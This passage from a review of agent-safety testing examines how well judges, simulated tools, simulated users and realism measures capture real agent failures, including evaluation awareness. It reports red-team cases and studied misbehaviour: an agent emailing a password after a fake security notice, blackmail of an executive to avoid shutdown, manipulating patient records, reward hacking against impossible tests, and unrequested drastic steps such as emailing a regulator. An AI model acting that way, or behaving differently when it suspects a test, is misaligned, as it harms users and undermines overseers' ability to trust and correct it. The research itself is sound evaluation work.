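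The judge did better than that figure suggests. The reviewers disagreed with each other on eight answers, and the pairwise agreement rates imply that the judge disagreed with both of them on only two. In the main experiments, agents with the same three models and search set-up gave unsafe answers 85% to 91% of the time. If the 200 answers were similar, the judge would have flagged about 170 of them, and at most two of those flags would have been clear errors, so about 99% would have been correct.

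The reviewers checked the answer against a list of harms. Nobody asked them whether the planted page could have appeared in a real search, and an answer can match the list even if no real site would publish such a page.

As a control, the researchers also put the same 300 queries to an agent three times each without the planted page, and the judge flagged 8 of the 900 answers. Seven recommended a product too strongly, and one made up information after a failed search. The control is good evidence that the planted page caused the failures in the main test. The researchers acknowledge that simulated tests inevitably differ from real threats, and they describe the control as a sanity check, not a full calibration against the real world.

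*LPS-Bench*, which gives agents mock tools, reports 96.2% agreement between its judge and reviewers. The sample was well designed for testing a judge. It contained 72 runs from each of three models, spread across nine types of risk and chosen without regard to the judge's verdicts. The reviewers did not see those verdicts.

In one of the test's cases, a user asks for theatre tickets for "the product leads" and wants to pay with the card from last time. The mock tools return several saved cards, and the agent books without asking. Reviewers can confirm from the record that it guessed, but not that an agent in a real office would have had no staff list or purchase history to consult. Experts checked each case before it entered the test, including whether the mock tools worked and the criteria captured the violation, but the 96.2% doesn't measure how well they did those checks.

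The difference between a correct label and a realistic failure is clearest in *SIRAJ*, by Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025). They built a system that rewrites a test case until the agent does something unsafe. To check their judge, they labelled 100 randomly chosen runs by agents that used GPT-5-mini, and the judge agreed with 94 of the labels. Their description of the check doesn't specify how many people labelled the runs or whether they had seen the judge's verdicts.

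In one of the published runs, a fake security notice asks the user to confirm their current email password. On the third attempt, when the user's instruction is more urgent, the agent calls a tool that returns the password, "123456789", and sends an email. People and a judge would readily agree that this is unsafe. But an ordinary email service doesn't supply its users' passwords on request, so an agent in real use might have had no password to send. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test agents don't fully simulate the complex environments and data of real agents.

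Judge agreement is not a validity rate, even when the tests run on real systems. *LITMUS* (2026) tries to trick agents into harmful actions on real operating systems. Six student volunteers labelled 351 cases, two to a case, and the researchers settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the final labels and the automatic ones was 0.960 for what the agent had done to the computer and 0.918 for what it had written. The first figure is understandably higher, because a program identifies changes to the computer by comparing snapshots with patterns the researchers set in advance. The students also checked the commands that take the snapshots and restore the computer between cases, and found failures in 1.42% and 2.85% of cases respectively. Those checks help to rule out faults in the test environment, but the students did not judge how likely anyone was to encounter such an attack.

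A judge can also agree closely with people because both miss the same failures. In *FINCOSMOS*, kappa was 0.87 between the judge and the experts, close to the 0.93 between the two experts. Yet some failures didn't show up in the conversation or the report the judge read, and only a program that checked the delivered files could catch them.

### When people rate realism

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about realism in *ATBench*, a set of 1,000 trajectories for testing judges. A language model wrote every trajectory, including the user's requests, the tools' responses and the agent's actions, from a plan that specified whether the run should end safely. No agent was tested, so the unsafe runs are examples of what a failure might look like.

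Three graduate students who worked on agent safety rated 50 runs each on a scale where 1 meant clearly unrealistic, 3 uncertain and 5 realistic. The average rating was 4.09. Tool descriptions scored highest, at 4.15, probably because most of them came from real public interfaces. User requests scored lowest, at 4.02. The researchers suspect this is because simulated users tend to put all their background and constraints into one message, while real people write shorter messages or spread the details over several turns.

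The researchers warn against assuming that the runs are distributed like those of deployed agents. One reason is that they produced safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios, so 497 of the 1,000 runs are unsafe. Realism ratings can't correct for this, because a rater may reasonably give every unsafe run a 5 if each one could happen, even though a real agent might produce one such run in ten thousand.

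Five reviewers from the research team also read all 1,000 runs and corrected labels that the record didn't support. They changed the safe or unsafe label on only five runs, four from unsafe to safe and one the reverse, which left 497 unsafe runs. The set must therefore have started with 500 unsafe runs, of which the reviewers accepted 496, or 99.2%. This rate is less impressive than it looks because the reviewers were confirming that a model had written the kind of story it was told to write. They don't seem to have approved everything automatically, because they corrected the detailed labels, such as the source of the risk, on 129 of the 497 unsafe runs.

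Training a small model on 2,000 further invented runs from the same generator raised its accuracy from 81.0% to 87.6% on R-Judge, which the researchers describe as a set of real agent records. This is indirect evidence that the invented failures share some features with real ones, but it doesn't show which individual runs are realistic.

Jia and colleagues' scenario check belongs with these ratings because it covered the quality of scenarios before any agent had acted in them. In that check, 95.9% of judgments passed.

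### Putting the numbers side by side

| Study | What people reviewed | Reviewers | Result | Question the number answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu, as Li and colleagues report it | Failures the test had identified | Not given in the survey's entry | 68.8% accepted | Was the failure confirmed? |
| Jones and colleagues | 166 flagged runs | Three researchers, by majority vote | 79.5% accepted | Was the failure confirmed? |
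| *FINCOSMOS* | 60 failed sessions | Two experts | 88% blamed on the agent | Was the agent at fault? |
| *SafeSearch* | 200 random answers | Two of the researchers | 95% agreement among both people and the judge | Did the judge agree with people? |
| *LPS-Bench* | 216 runs | Two internal annotators | 96.2% agreement on the 210 runs where they agreed | Did the judge agree with people? |
| Zhou and colleagues | 100 random runs | Number not given | 94% agreement | Did the judge agree with people? |
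| *LITMUS* | 351 cases | Six students, two per case | Kappa of 0.918 and 0.960 | Did the judge agree with people? |
| *ATBench* | 50 runs per reviewer | Three graduate students | 4.09 out of 5 | Did the run look realistic? |

Only the figures for ToolEmu and AutoElicit are validity rates, though the *FINCOSMOS* figure measures something close to one. *LPS-Bench* has the highest percentage in the table and ToolEmu the lowest, but ToolEmu's reviewers faced a harder question. Reviewers and a judge could agree on every run and the validity rate would still be zero if the simulator had left out a detail that would have prevented every mistake. Conversely, a judge that misses half of the failures might agree poorly with people even though nearly everything it flags is real.

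ToolEmu's validity rate of 68.8% and AutoElicit's 79.5% can't be ranked. AutoElicit's own rate varied by more than the gap between them, from 69% to 89% depending on severity and from 60% to 90% depending on how many votes a run needed. The gap might exist because AutoElicit ran on real software while ToolEmu simulated its tools, but the agents were also of different generations, and AutoElicit's reviewers rejected accidental slips, which ToolEmu's may have accepted. A fair comparison would need the same reviewers to ask the same questions about flagged runs from both tests, at matching levels of severity and without seeing the judge's explanations.

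## How simulated tools and users differ from real ones

Because a transcript can't show how a real tool or person would have behaved, several teams have compared simulators directly with recorded calls, running code, human customers and the lights in a real house. Most of these teams wanted to train agents or measure how often agents finish a task, not how often they cause harm, so their results only partly apply to safety tests.

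### How a tool simulator writes a response

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye et al., 2025) describes a simulator that handles each tool call in two stages. First, an ordinary program checks that the tool exists and that the agent supplied the required parameters in the right format. A language model then looks for subtler problems, such as a start date that falls after the end date or a customer who isn't in the records. If either check finds a problem, the simulator returns an error message. Otherwise, the model writes a response. When the scenario's records determine the answer, the model works it out from them, so if the agent requests a seat on a full flight, the model replies that none is available. When they don't, the model makes up a plausible answer that fits the tool's description.

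Made-up answers can be too convenient, like the password that the simulated email tool supplied in the *SIRAJ* run. They can also leave out something useful. In the rent run, the payment tool's description might not specify what a search returns alongside each payee's name. The simulator then has to fill the gap, and what it returns determines whether the agent can tell the two Millers apart. Castellani and colleagues found that gaps in the tool's description were the main source of errors on valid calls. They dropped the affected tools from their collection, but a tester can't do that when the goal is to learn how an agent would behave with a particular bank's payment tool.

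The team checked 200 of the simulator's responses by hand and found 94% correct. On 20 tools from another benchmark, where a program produces the correct responses, the simulator matched 151 of 161, also 94%. Most of the mismatches arose because the program ran its checks in a different order. The team also used an automatic judge on a much larger set, and reported the simulator's accuracy there as both 86% and 94% without explaining the difference. In the breakdown behind the 86% figure, the simulator correctly handled 95.9% of calls with basic formatting errors, but only 83.6% of calls that broke a tool's own rules and 82.5% of valid calls.

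If errors were independent, 94% accuracy per response would leave a run with ten tool calls free of simulator errors about 54% of the time, and a run with twenty calls about 29% of the time. The true shares are probably higher, because the test calls were deliberately difficult and the errors clustered in a few tools. In the large check, 57% of tools had no errors in eight to ten calls, and about 10% had two or more.

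Some kinds of error matter more than others. The first two columns below come from the automatic check, and the third gives the likely effect on a safety test.

| Simulator's mistake | Share of mistakes | Possible effect on a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| It returned an error for a valid call | 58.3% | The agent tries to get round an obstacle that a real tool would not have created |
| It reported the right status with wrong or malformed content | 31.5% | The agent acts on false information |
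| It accepted a call that should have failed | 10.0% | A harmful action goes through that a real tool would have blocked |

Castellani and colleagues consider this mix favourable because they are producing training data. When their simulator wrongly rejects a call, the system tries again, whereas a wrongly accepted call would enter the data unnoticed. Invented errors are more of a problem in a safety test. The OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. If a simulated bank refuses a valid payment, an agent might try to pay from an account it was not supposed to touch, and reviewers would think it reckless. The error could also hide a failure, because a more cautious agent might give up before reaching the point where it would have misbehaved.

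The 94% is also weak evidence about real services. A language model invented the *SynthTools* tools, so the only standard for a correct response was the tool's own description.

### Losing track of what has changed

Tools change things as well as answer questions, and their later responses have to reflect those changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a language model simulating a tool can fail at this. It can make up a plausible but incorrect change, contradict itself within a single response, or lose an earlier change because nothing outside the conversation stores it. The paper calls this last failure state drift.

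In the rent run, state drift might mean that the payment tool confirms a transfer of 1,450 dollars but still shows the old balance three calls later. An agent that checked the balance could reasonably conclude that the payment had failed and send the money again. A judge would flag the double payment, and a reviewer would attribute the failure to the simulator only if they noticed that the balance had never changed.

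*EnvSimBench* tests one call at a time, so it does not measure state drift itself. For each of 400 calls, the researchers gave a model the call, the tool's code and all the data stored before the call. The model had to predict the tool's response and every change to the stored data, and the researchers ran the code to get the correct answers. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning turned off.

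The models predicted the stored data correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time, depending on the model, when it changed something. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% for calls that made one change and was at most 4% for calls that made five. For calls with many changes, models often predicted that nothing had changed.

The text of the response was often right even when the data were wrong. Four of the models reproduced the response exactly in 50% to 64% of the calls with three or more changes where they got the data wrong. Neither the agent nor a reviewer could spot such an error at the time. It would show up only if a later call depended on the data, and by then it might look like the agent's mistake.

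These scores probably exaggerate the problem for safety tests. A prediction counted as wrong if any detail differed, even a timestamp the code took from the clock, which no model could have known. Three-quarters of the sample were calls that change data, while agents in ordinary use may spend much of their time looking things up. However, the models had the tool's code and an accurate record of the current data. A simulator that works from a tool's description and the conversation so far has neither, so it can go wrong in more ways.

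Specialised training helped only slightly. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task predicted the data correctly in 45.3% of the 400 calls, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven general models, and its accuracy was also close to zero on calls with five or more changes. A more promising solution is to have a program keep the records instead of a language model, as Jia and colleagues did in the permit-office tests.

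### Building simulators from recordings

A program that simulates a tool needs the tool's rules, and official documentation often leaves some out. *MCP-Persona*, a test of agents in personal and workplace apps, recovers the missing rules from the apps themselves. For each tool, people wrote valid calls and a language model produced broken versions. The researchers ran both on the live service and recorded the responses. A language model then wrote a program that reproduced the recorded behaviour and kept track of stored data.

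The researchers tested the method on 50 real calls to Lark, a workplace app for messaging and calendars. Half of the calls had succeeded and half had failed. Before replaying each call, they set the simulator's records to match the real account at that moment, so that differences such as a missing contact couldn't cause a mismatch.

| Simulator | Valid calls wrongly rejected | Invalid calls wrongly accepted | Correct outcomes |
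|---|---|---|---|
| Built from documentation alone | 13 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 58% |
| Built from recorded calls | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 94% |

The eight invalid calls that the documentation-based simulator accepted matter most for safety, because an app may prevent harm by refusing an agent's call. Accepting invalid calls accounted for 38% of that simulator's mistakes, compared with 10% in *SynthTools*. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the invented tools in *SynthTools* had no rules beyond those in their descriptions, whereas Lark enforces rules that its documentation doesn't mention and that the simulator therefore couldn't reproduce. The comparison covers one app and few calls, but the gap between 58% and 94% is too large to be due to chance.

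OpenAI's researchers also used recordings to test coding agents. They wanted to know how an unreleased model would behave in the company's own work, where a session can involve hundreds of tool calls. Since the model couldn't safely act on live systems, they took about 120,000 employee Codex sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had a newer model, GPT-5.5, continue it. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses.

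The tool simulator had four aids:

- It could read the original session, so it could return the same result for an identical call and reproduce temporary outages.
- It had a copy of the codebase as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that didn't need a network and return the real output.
- It could search a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions.
- It could read from network services, but not change anything on them.

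To measure realism, the researchers showed another instance of GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picked the simulated ending. If the model couldn't tell the endings apart, the rate would be about 50%. The rate was 11.6% without the aids and 49.5% with all four. Each aid appeared to help on its own, and the gains added up.

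The improvement is impressive, but much of it came from simulating less. A command run in a copy of the real codebase returns a real result, and a response copied from the original session is a recording. A tester who writes a scenario about two payees called Miller has no original session and probably no copy of the bank's software, so 11.6% is likely to be a better guide for that tester than 49.5%. Even when an original session exists, it helps less if the new model acts very differently from the old one.

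The judge was also the same model as the simulator, so it may have overlooked mistakes it tends to make itself. *EnvSimBench* shows that a response can look real and still be wrong. OpenAI's researchers have some evidence that such errors didn't distort the results much. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. This comparison is more relevant than the win rate because the simulation is meant to reproduce the model's behaviour, and a judge's failure to spot the fake is only indirect evidence that it does.

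### Simulated users

Two teams have compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests. A simulated user normally plays the customer by following written instructions, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded on 67.0% of 115 shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and on 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers couldn't tell whether the newer model was a more capable customer or had seen the tasks in its training data. A margin of error calculated from tests with only one simulated user doesn't include this variation between simulated users.

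They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, which they defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the gap was larger at some difficulty levels. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

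Some of this pattern may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 15% of the time in the long run has a 44% chance of failing it five times in a row, so the hardest group probably included some tasks that the agent had failed every time partly through bad luck. Those tasks would, on average, have looked easier in a second test, even with the same simulated customer.

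The agent also did better with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The gap persisted after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Testing with a single simulated user cannot reveal such a difference.

The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched by task difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers and 62.2% of those with people. If those samples were typical, the agent alone would have been at fault in about 24 of every 100 simulated conversations and 13 of every 100 with Americans, even though conversations with Americans failed slightly more often. A simulated test could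 therefore overstate how often the agent alone causes a failure and understate how often failures have other causes.

In a second, larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 shopping and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, which the researchers describe as an "easy mode", and succeeded up to 77.8% of the time with them.

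The transcripts help to explain why:

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Messages that switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tend to give all the relevant details at once, whereas a person might open with a first name and a vague request. When the agent makes a mistake, simulated customers are less likely than people to complain and more likely to politely try something else. The researchers counted these behaviours by matching words and patterns, so the percentages are approximate.

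Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of how closely simulated users resemble people into a score from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more humanlike, and four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or humans did no better. When the team rewrote one model's prompt to reflect their findings about real customers, some of its habits became more human, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Asking the model to be less polite was not enough, though the trial covered only 50 tasks and a better prompt might still work.

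Simulated users who are too cooperative could distort a safety test in either direction. Suppose a real tenant writes "pay Miller the rent", and the agent has to choose between D. Miller and Dana Miller. A simulated tenant might give the landlord's full name and account number in the first message, so the agent would never face that choice and the test would miss a real failure. A simulated tenant might also accept a payment to Dana Miller when a real one might have objected, and the test would then record a harm that a person would have prevented. The size of these effects is unknown because both studies measured whether the agent completed a task, not whether it did anything dangerous.

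These comparisons are also limited because the human participants were playing a part. A real customer returning shoes knows which pair they want to return without being told, so some of the mistakes that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to people may have come from misreading the instructions. Real customers may also be more persistent, because their own money is at stake.

Replacing simulated users with people doesn't solve the labelling problem either. Of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study considered 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they considered 33% failures or only partial successes. The program checks for one exact final state, so it can reject a reasonable alternative solution. But customers can also be wrong, since they may leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong order.

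### Failures that simulation misses

The ToolEmu study examined whether simulated failures could really happen, while *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for runs that pass in simulation but fail in reality.

Researchers tested smart-home commands in a simulator called SimuHome and then in a real home, with a camera monitoring the lights. They first verified that the camera could tell whether a light was on or off. In each trial they sent a command, waited for a set time, often a fraction of a second, and then checked the result in several ways. All 240 main light trials passed in SimuHome, but in the real home the results differed greatly depending on the check.

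| What the researchers checked in the real home | Failures among the 240 trials |
|---|---|
| Whether the system had reported the command as complete | 240 |
| Whether the system reported the light in the right state | 20 |
| Whether the camera saw the light in the right state | 42 |
| Whether the light was in the right state after it had settled | 0 |

Every light eventually responded correctly. The 42 failures the camera recorded were brief, and with delays of up to a quarter of a second they occurred only when lights were being turned off. The 17.5% failure rate has no meaning outside the experiment because it depends on how soon the researchers chose to look. But the simulator had no equivalent of the delay between a device receiving a command and carrying it out. That delay is harmless with a light. Zhan and colleagues chose lights because they couldn't safely experiment with burners.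 An agent that switches off a heater and immediately reports that it is off could make the same mistake with worse consequences.

In these trials the commands followed a fixed plan. In 32 further trials, where an AI agent chose the actions, the camera recorded 12 failures, and again all the lights ended up in the right state.

Replaying 160 of the trials through a second simulator didn't help, because it never disagreed with SimuHome on a trial that both could judge. The second simulator updates every tenth of a second, so it couldn't judge trials with the shortest delay. Requiring both simulators to approve a run reduced the apparent error rate only because the second gave no verdict on those trials. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that agreement among several simulated users makes a result less likely to depend on one model or prompt, but can't replace a check with people.

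Real devices also differ from one another in ways that are hard to predict. In the main home, after someone turned on a television by other means, the system continued to report it as off for at least two and a half minutes. Zhan and colleagues also ran 200 trials with a relay-controlled lamp in an office and a second home, and found no failures in the reported or final state. The systems there changed a device's reported state only after the device confirmed the change. Failures lasting a fraction of a second could still have occurred, because the cameras at those sites were too slow to detect them.

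The researchers used the physical trials to predict which tests that passed in simulation would fail on real devices. In all eleven later sessions, their method beat a cruder forecast that ignored the type of check. A table of each device's past delays beat their method in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting. Both methods depend on measurements from real devices, and the prediction results come from a single home, so a tester elsewhere would need to take new measurements.

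### Do realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour?

If simulators hide some failures and invent others, the realism of a test should affect how safe an agent appears. Li and colleagues conclude from their survey of 40 agent-safety benchmarks that this effect is systematic. ToolEmu's safest agent had a failure rate of 23.9%, which is low for the field. For example, according to the survey, GPT-4o completed 48% to 55% of the harmful tasks in a test called AgentHarm without any attempt to trick it. This difference alone does not show that realistic tests reveal more unsafe behaviour.

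The ToolEmu and AgentHarm figures can't support that inference because they measure different things. AgentHarm's users ask for something harmful, so the agent fails by complying. Li and colleagues cite ToolEmu as evidence about agents that make mistakes while carrying out otherwise reasonable plans. The agents were different too, and in Jia and colleagues' tests, changing the agent alone produced a bigger gap than the one between ToolEmu and AgentHarm.

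Comparing model-imitated tools with the rest of the survey doesn't help, because ToolEmu is the survey's only example of them and has its own tasks, judge and definition of harm. Li and colleagues' own experiment is a further reason for caution. They ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

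Isolating the effect of realism requires running the same agent on the same tasks and changing only the tools or the users. Zhou and colleagues did this for users, and the agent usually looked better with simulated users. For tools, *MCP-Persona* and *SimVerity* come closest, but they compare individual calls and device commands. Those comparisons don't show the overall effect on an agent's failure rate, because a simulator that is too strict would push the rate in the opposite direction from one that is too lenient.

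## Whether agents behave the same when a test looks like a test

A reviewer might find the rent run plausible, since tenants have landlords and people share surnames. But two payees with nearly identical names and no other details look like something a tester would write, and an agent that noticed this could have concluded that no real money was at stake. The reviewer would then confirm a failure that happened in a situation the agent didn't believe was real.

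Test awareness, which many papers call evaluation awareness, is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It could make the measured failure rate too low or too high. An agent that would guess in real use might instead ask which Miller is the landlord because it expects a grader to penalise guessing. Another might guess because it thinks the bank is imaginary, when it would have asked a real tenant.

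### Suspicion can raise or lower the failure rate

The clearest evidence that suspecting a test improves behaviour comes from experiments that alter the model but not the scenario. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, an agent at a fictional company reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 0% of runs. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, the rate rose to about 7% (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes the same pattern for covert harmful behaviour, which increases when researchers remove test awareness and decreases when they add it. Altering a model's internals can have side effects, so the 7% suggests that suspicion was preventing some blackmail, but it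 is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail a real person.

Gemini often behaves differently when a test looks like a test. In Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, researchers tested it on three sets of scenarios, including a version of the blackmail scenario. In another, an agent must make a clinic's patient records 100% complete before an audit, although some data are missing. An automatic judge used Gemini's reasoning to identify the runs in which Gemini clearly regarded the situation as contrived, and recorded what Gemini thought the situation was.

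| What Gemini took the scenario to be | Unethical actions, compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to trick it | Almost none |
| A test of its safety or ethics | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of its abilities | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

Because these tendencies offset each other, Gemini acted unethically almost as often in the clearly suspicious runs as it did overall. Its reasoning could also be muddled. In one run it identified "a classic AI ethics test", manipulated the data anyway and praised the "incredibly clever puzzle". The researchers say they found an association and did not show that the beliefs caused the behaviour. Still, if the association holds, a tester can't treat a failure rate as a lower or upper bound on the rate in real use.

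A model may also misbehave because it guesses that researchers hope to see misbehaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* supports this explanation with an experiment in which training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of a test. The paper also reports that models kept suspecting a test after being told they were in real use, so testers can't solve the problem by adding that assurance to the instructions.

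### How to measure whether a test looks real

The simplest measure is to count the runs in which a model's output mentions that it may be in a test. This misses runs in which a model detects signs of a test but doesn't mention them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the internal activations of six open-weight models. At its best layer in each model, the probe distinguished test prompts from real users' prompts with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But on questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. The probe's rating of how test-like a prompt was barely predicted whether the model would mention a test (the correlation never exceeded 0.19).

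The probe may partly be detecting that test questions are written differently from ordinary chats, rather than a belief about being in a test. But artificially strengthening the signal made several models more likely to talk about tests, so the signal and the belief are connected. A transcript that doesn't mention testing is therefore weak evidence that the agent believed the scenario was real.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use a different measure, the realism win rate. OpenAI's researchers used it to compare the endings of coding sessions, but Kissane and colleagues compare whole transcripts:

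1. Run the simulated test and keep the transcript.
2. Collect transcripts of real use. They used 25 real coding sessions and, separately, a mixture of 30 transcripts that included harmful requests and users in unusual or vulnerable situations.
3. Show a judge model the test transcript alongside one real transcript, tell it that one of the two comes from a test, and ask it to rank them by realism.
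4. Repeat this with every real transcript, and work out how often the judge ranks the test transcript as the more realistic.

If the test transcript beats 2 of 25 real ones, its win rate is 8%. The rate would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart. Comparing pairs works better than asking for a score. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate single transcripts from 0 to 10, it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

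The win rate measures whether a model can spot a test when prompted to look for one, but an agent busy with a task may never consider whether it is in a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore regard the win rate as closer to an upper bound on test awareness, and the share of runs in which a model says it suspects a test as a lower bound. The win rate also depends heavily on the judge. A rate above 50% means that the judge found the audits more convincing than the real thing. When each model judged its own audits, the standard audits won 66% of comparisons with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and 3% with the more capable Claude Opus 4.7.

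### What gives a test away

Most studies of realism use Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. A language model called the auditor receives a short scenario, then plays the user and makes up the tools' responses while the agent under test works. By default the auditor also invents the agent's instructions, its list of tools and any code the agent works on.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real versions of all three. Their scenarios tested for reward hacking, which means getting a passing grade without doing the work. The agent had to fix a bug, but one of the tests was impossible to pass, and the user had told the agent not to change the tests. Across 50 audits, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged transcripts as "too clean" much less often, but it flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase gives the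 auditor more to keep track of.

Sonnet 4.5 cheated at about the same rate with or without the real materials. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the margin of error was wide. These results are mildly reassuring for anyone who relies on the less realistic scenarios. However, the judge still picked out the improved audits about two-thirds of the time, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that models might change their behaviour only when they are nearly certain which situation they are in. If so, the gain in realism may have been too small to affect the models' behaviour.

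Real materials didn't help when the scenario itself was odd. In one scenario, an agent doing small coding jobs receives an alert that a new model will replace it and finds that it can edit the shutdown script. With real materials, the win rate against the mixed set of real transcripts stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario to put the agent in the middle of a detailed research project raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

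Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking tool response, from suspicion caused by the task, such as an opportunity to sabotage research. They re-created ordinary coding sessions by their colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute in a copy of a commercial coding assistant. The three Claude models used for this comparison could hardly tell the re-creations from the originals, and the best was right 62% of the time. All three still rated sabotage scenarios in the same copy as more test-like than real use.

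The study also includes a small human check of runs that an automatic judge flagged as sabotage. Reviewers rejected every run they examined, and the study found no confirmed sabotage. This is less reassuring because the models could recognise the scenarios as tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering.

Suspicion that comes from the task may not be a serious problem. Souly and colleagues point out that if a real situation would look just as suspicious to the agent, the agent should behave the same way in the test as in real use. Kissane and colleagues have evidence that real situations can look suspicious. When they paired real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to rank chats with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro was less biased in this way. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku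 4.5 wrote new responses to real harmful requests, in about 1% of cases they said they might be in a test.

A harmful scenario can have a low realism win rate even if it is perfectly realistic. A safety test whose scenarios are much more dramatic than real use will make the agent suspicious in a way it rarely would be at work. Which of these applies depends on how often the scenario comes up in real use, and realism scores don't measure that.

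Better-written user messages don't solve the problem either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving the auditor a model that imitates real people's messages to make the simulated user sound human. The win rate for the first message in isolation rose from 23% to 47%, but the rate for whole conversations didn't improve. The judge mentioned unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases instead of 21%, but still cited the harmful subject matter and a story that developed too neatly as unrealistic.

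### More realistic audits find different failures

Later in 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make every step of an audit more convincing. Before the auditor sends a message or a tool response, a copy of the model under test criticises the draft and explains what would make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy chooses the most convincing version. The researchers ran 149 scenarios on four models, and two other models scored how concerning the tested models' behaviour was.

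| Model under test | Win rate, standard audits | Win rate, refined audits | Concerning behaviour in refined audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The transcripts suggest why the models diverged. In standard audits, the harmful request was usually blunt, and Sonnet 4.6 refused it. In refined audits, the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and the model often went along with it even after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in standard audits was mostly drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took those steps when it faced documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no human to contact. The refined audits never combined these conditions, so GPT-5.5 raised its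 concerns through normal channels instead.

These results don't isolate the effect of suspicion, because the refined audits were also longer, subtler and less faithful to the original scenario. For GPT-5.5, the score for how closely an audit followed its scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1, although the model's concerning behaviour also fell in the audits that stayed close to their scenario. The study does show that unrealistic audits can misrepresent which kinds of failure occur as well as how often.

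A test can also become so subtle that models miss the opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that rewriting scenarios and adding a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible steps together cut stated test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but when researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among mundane details.

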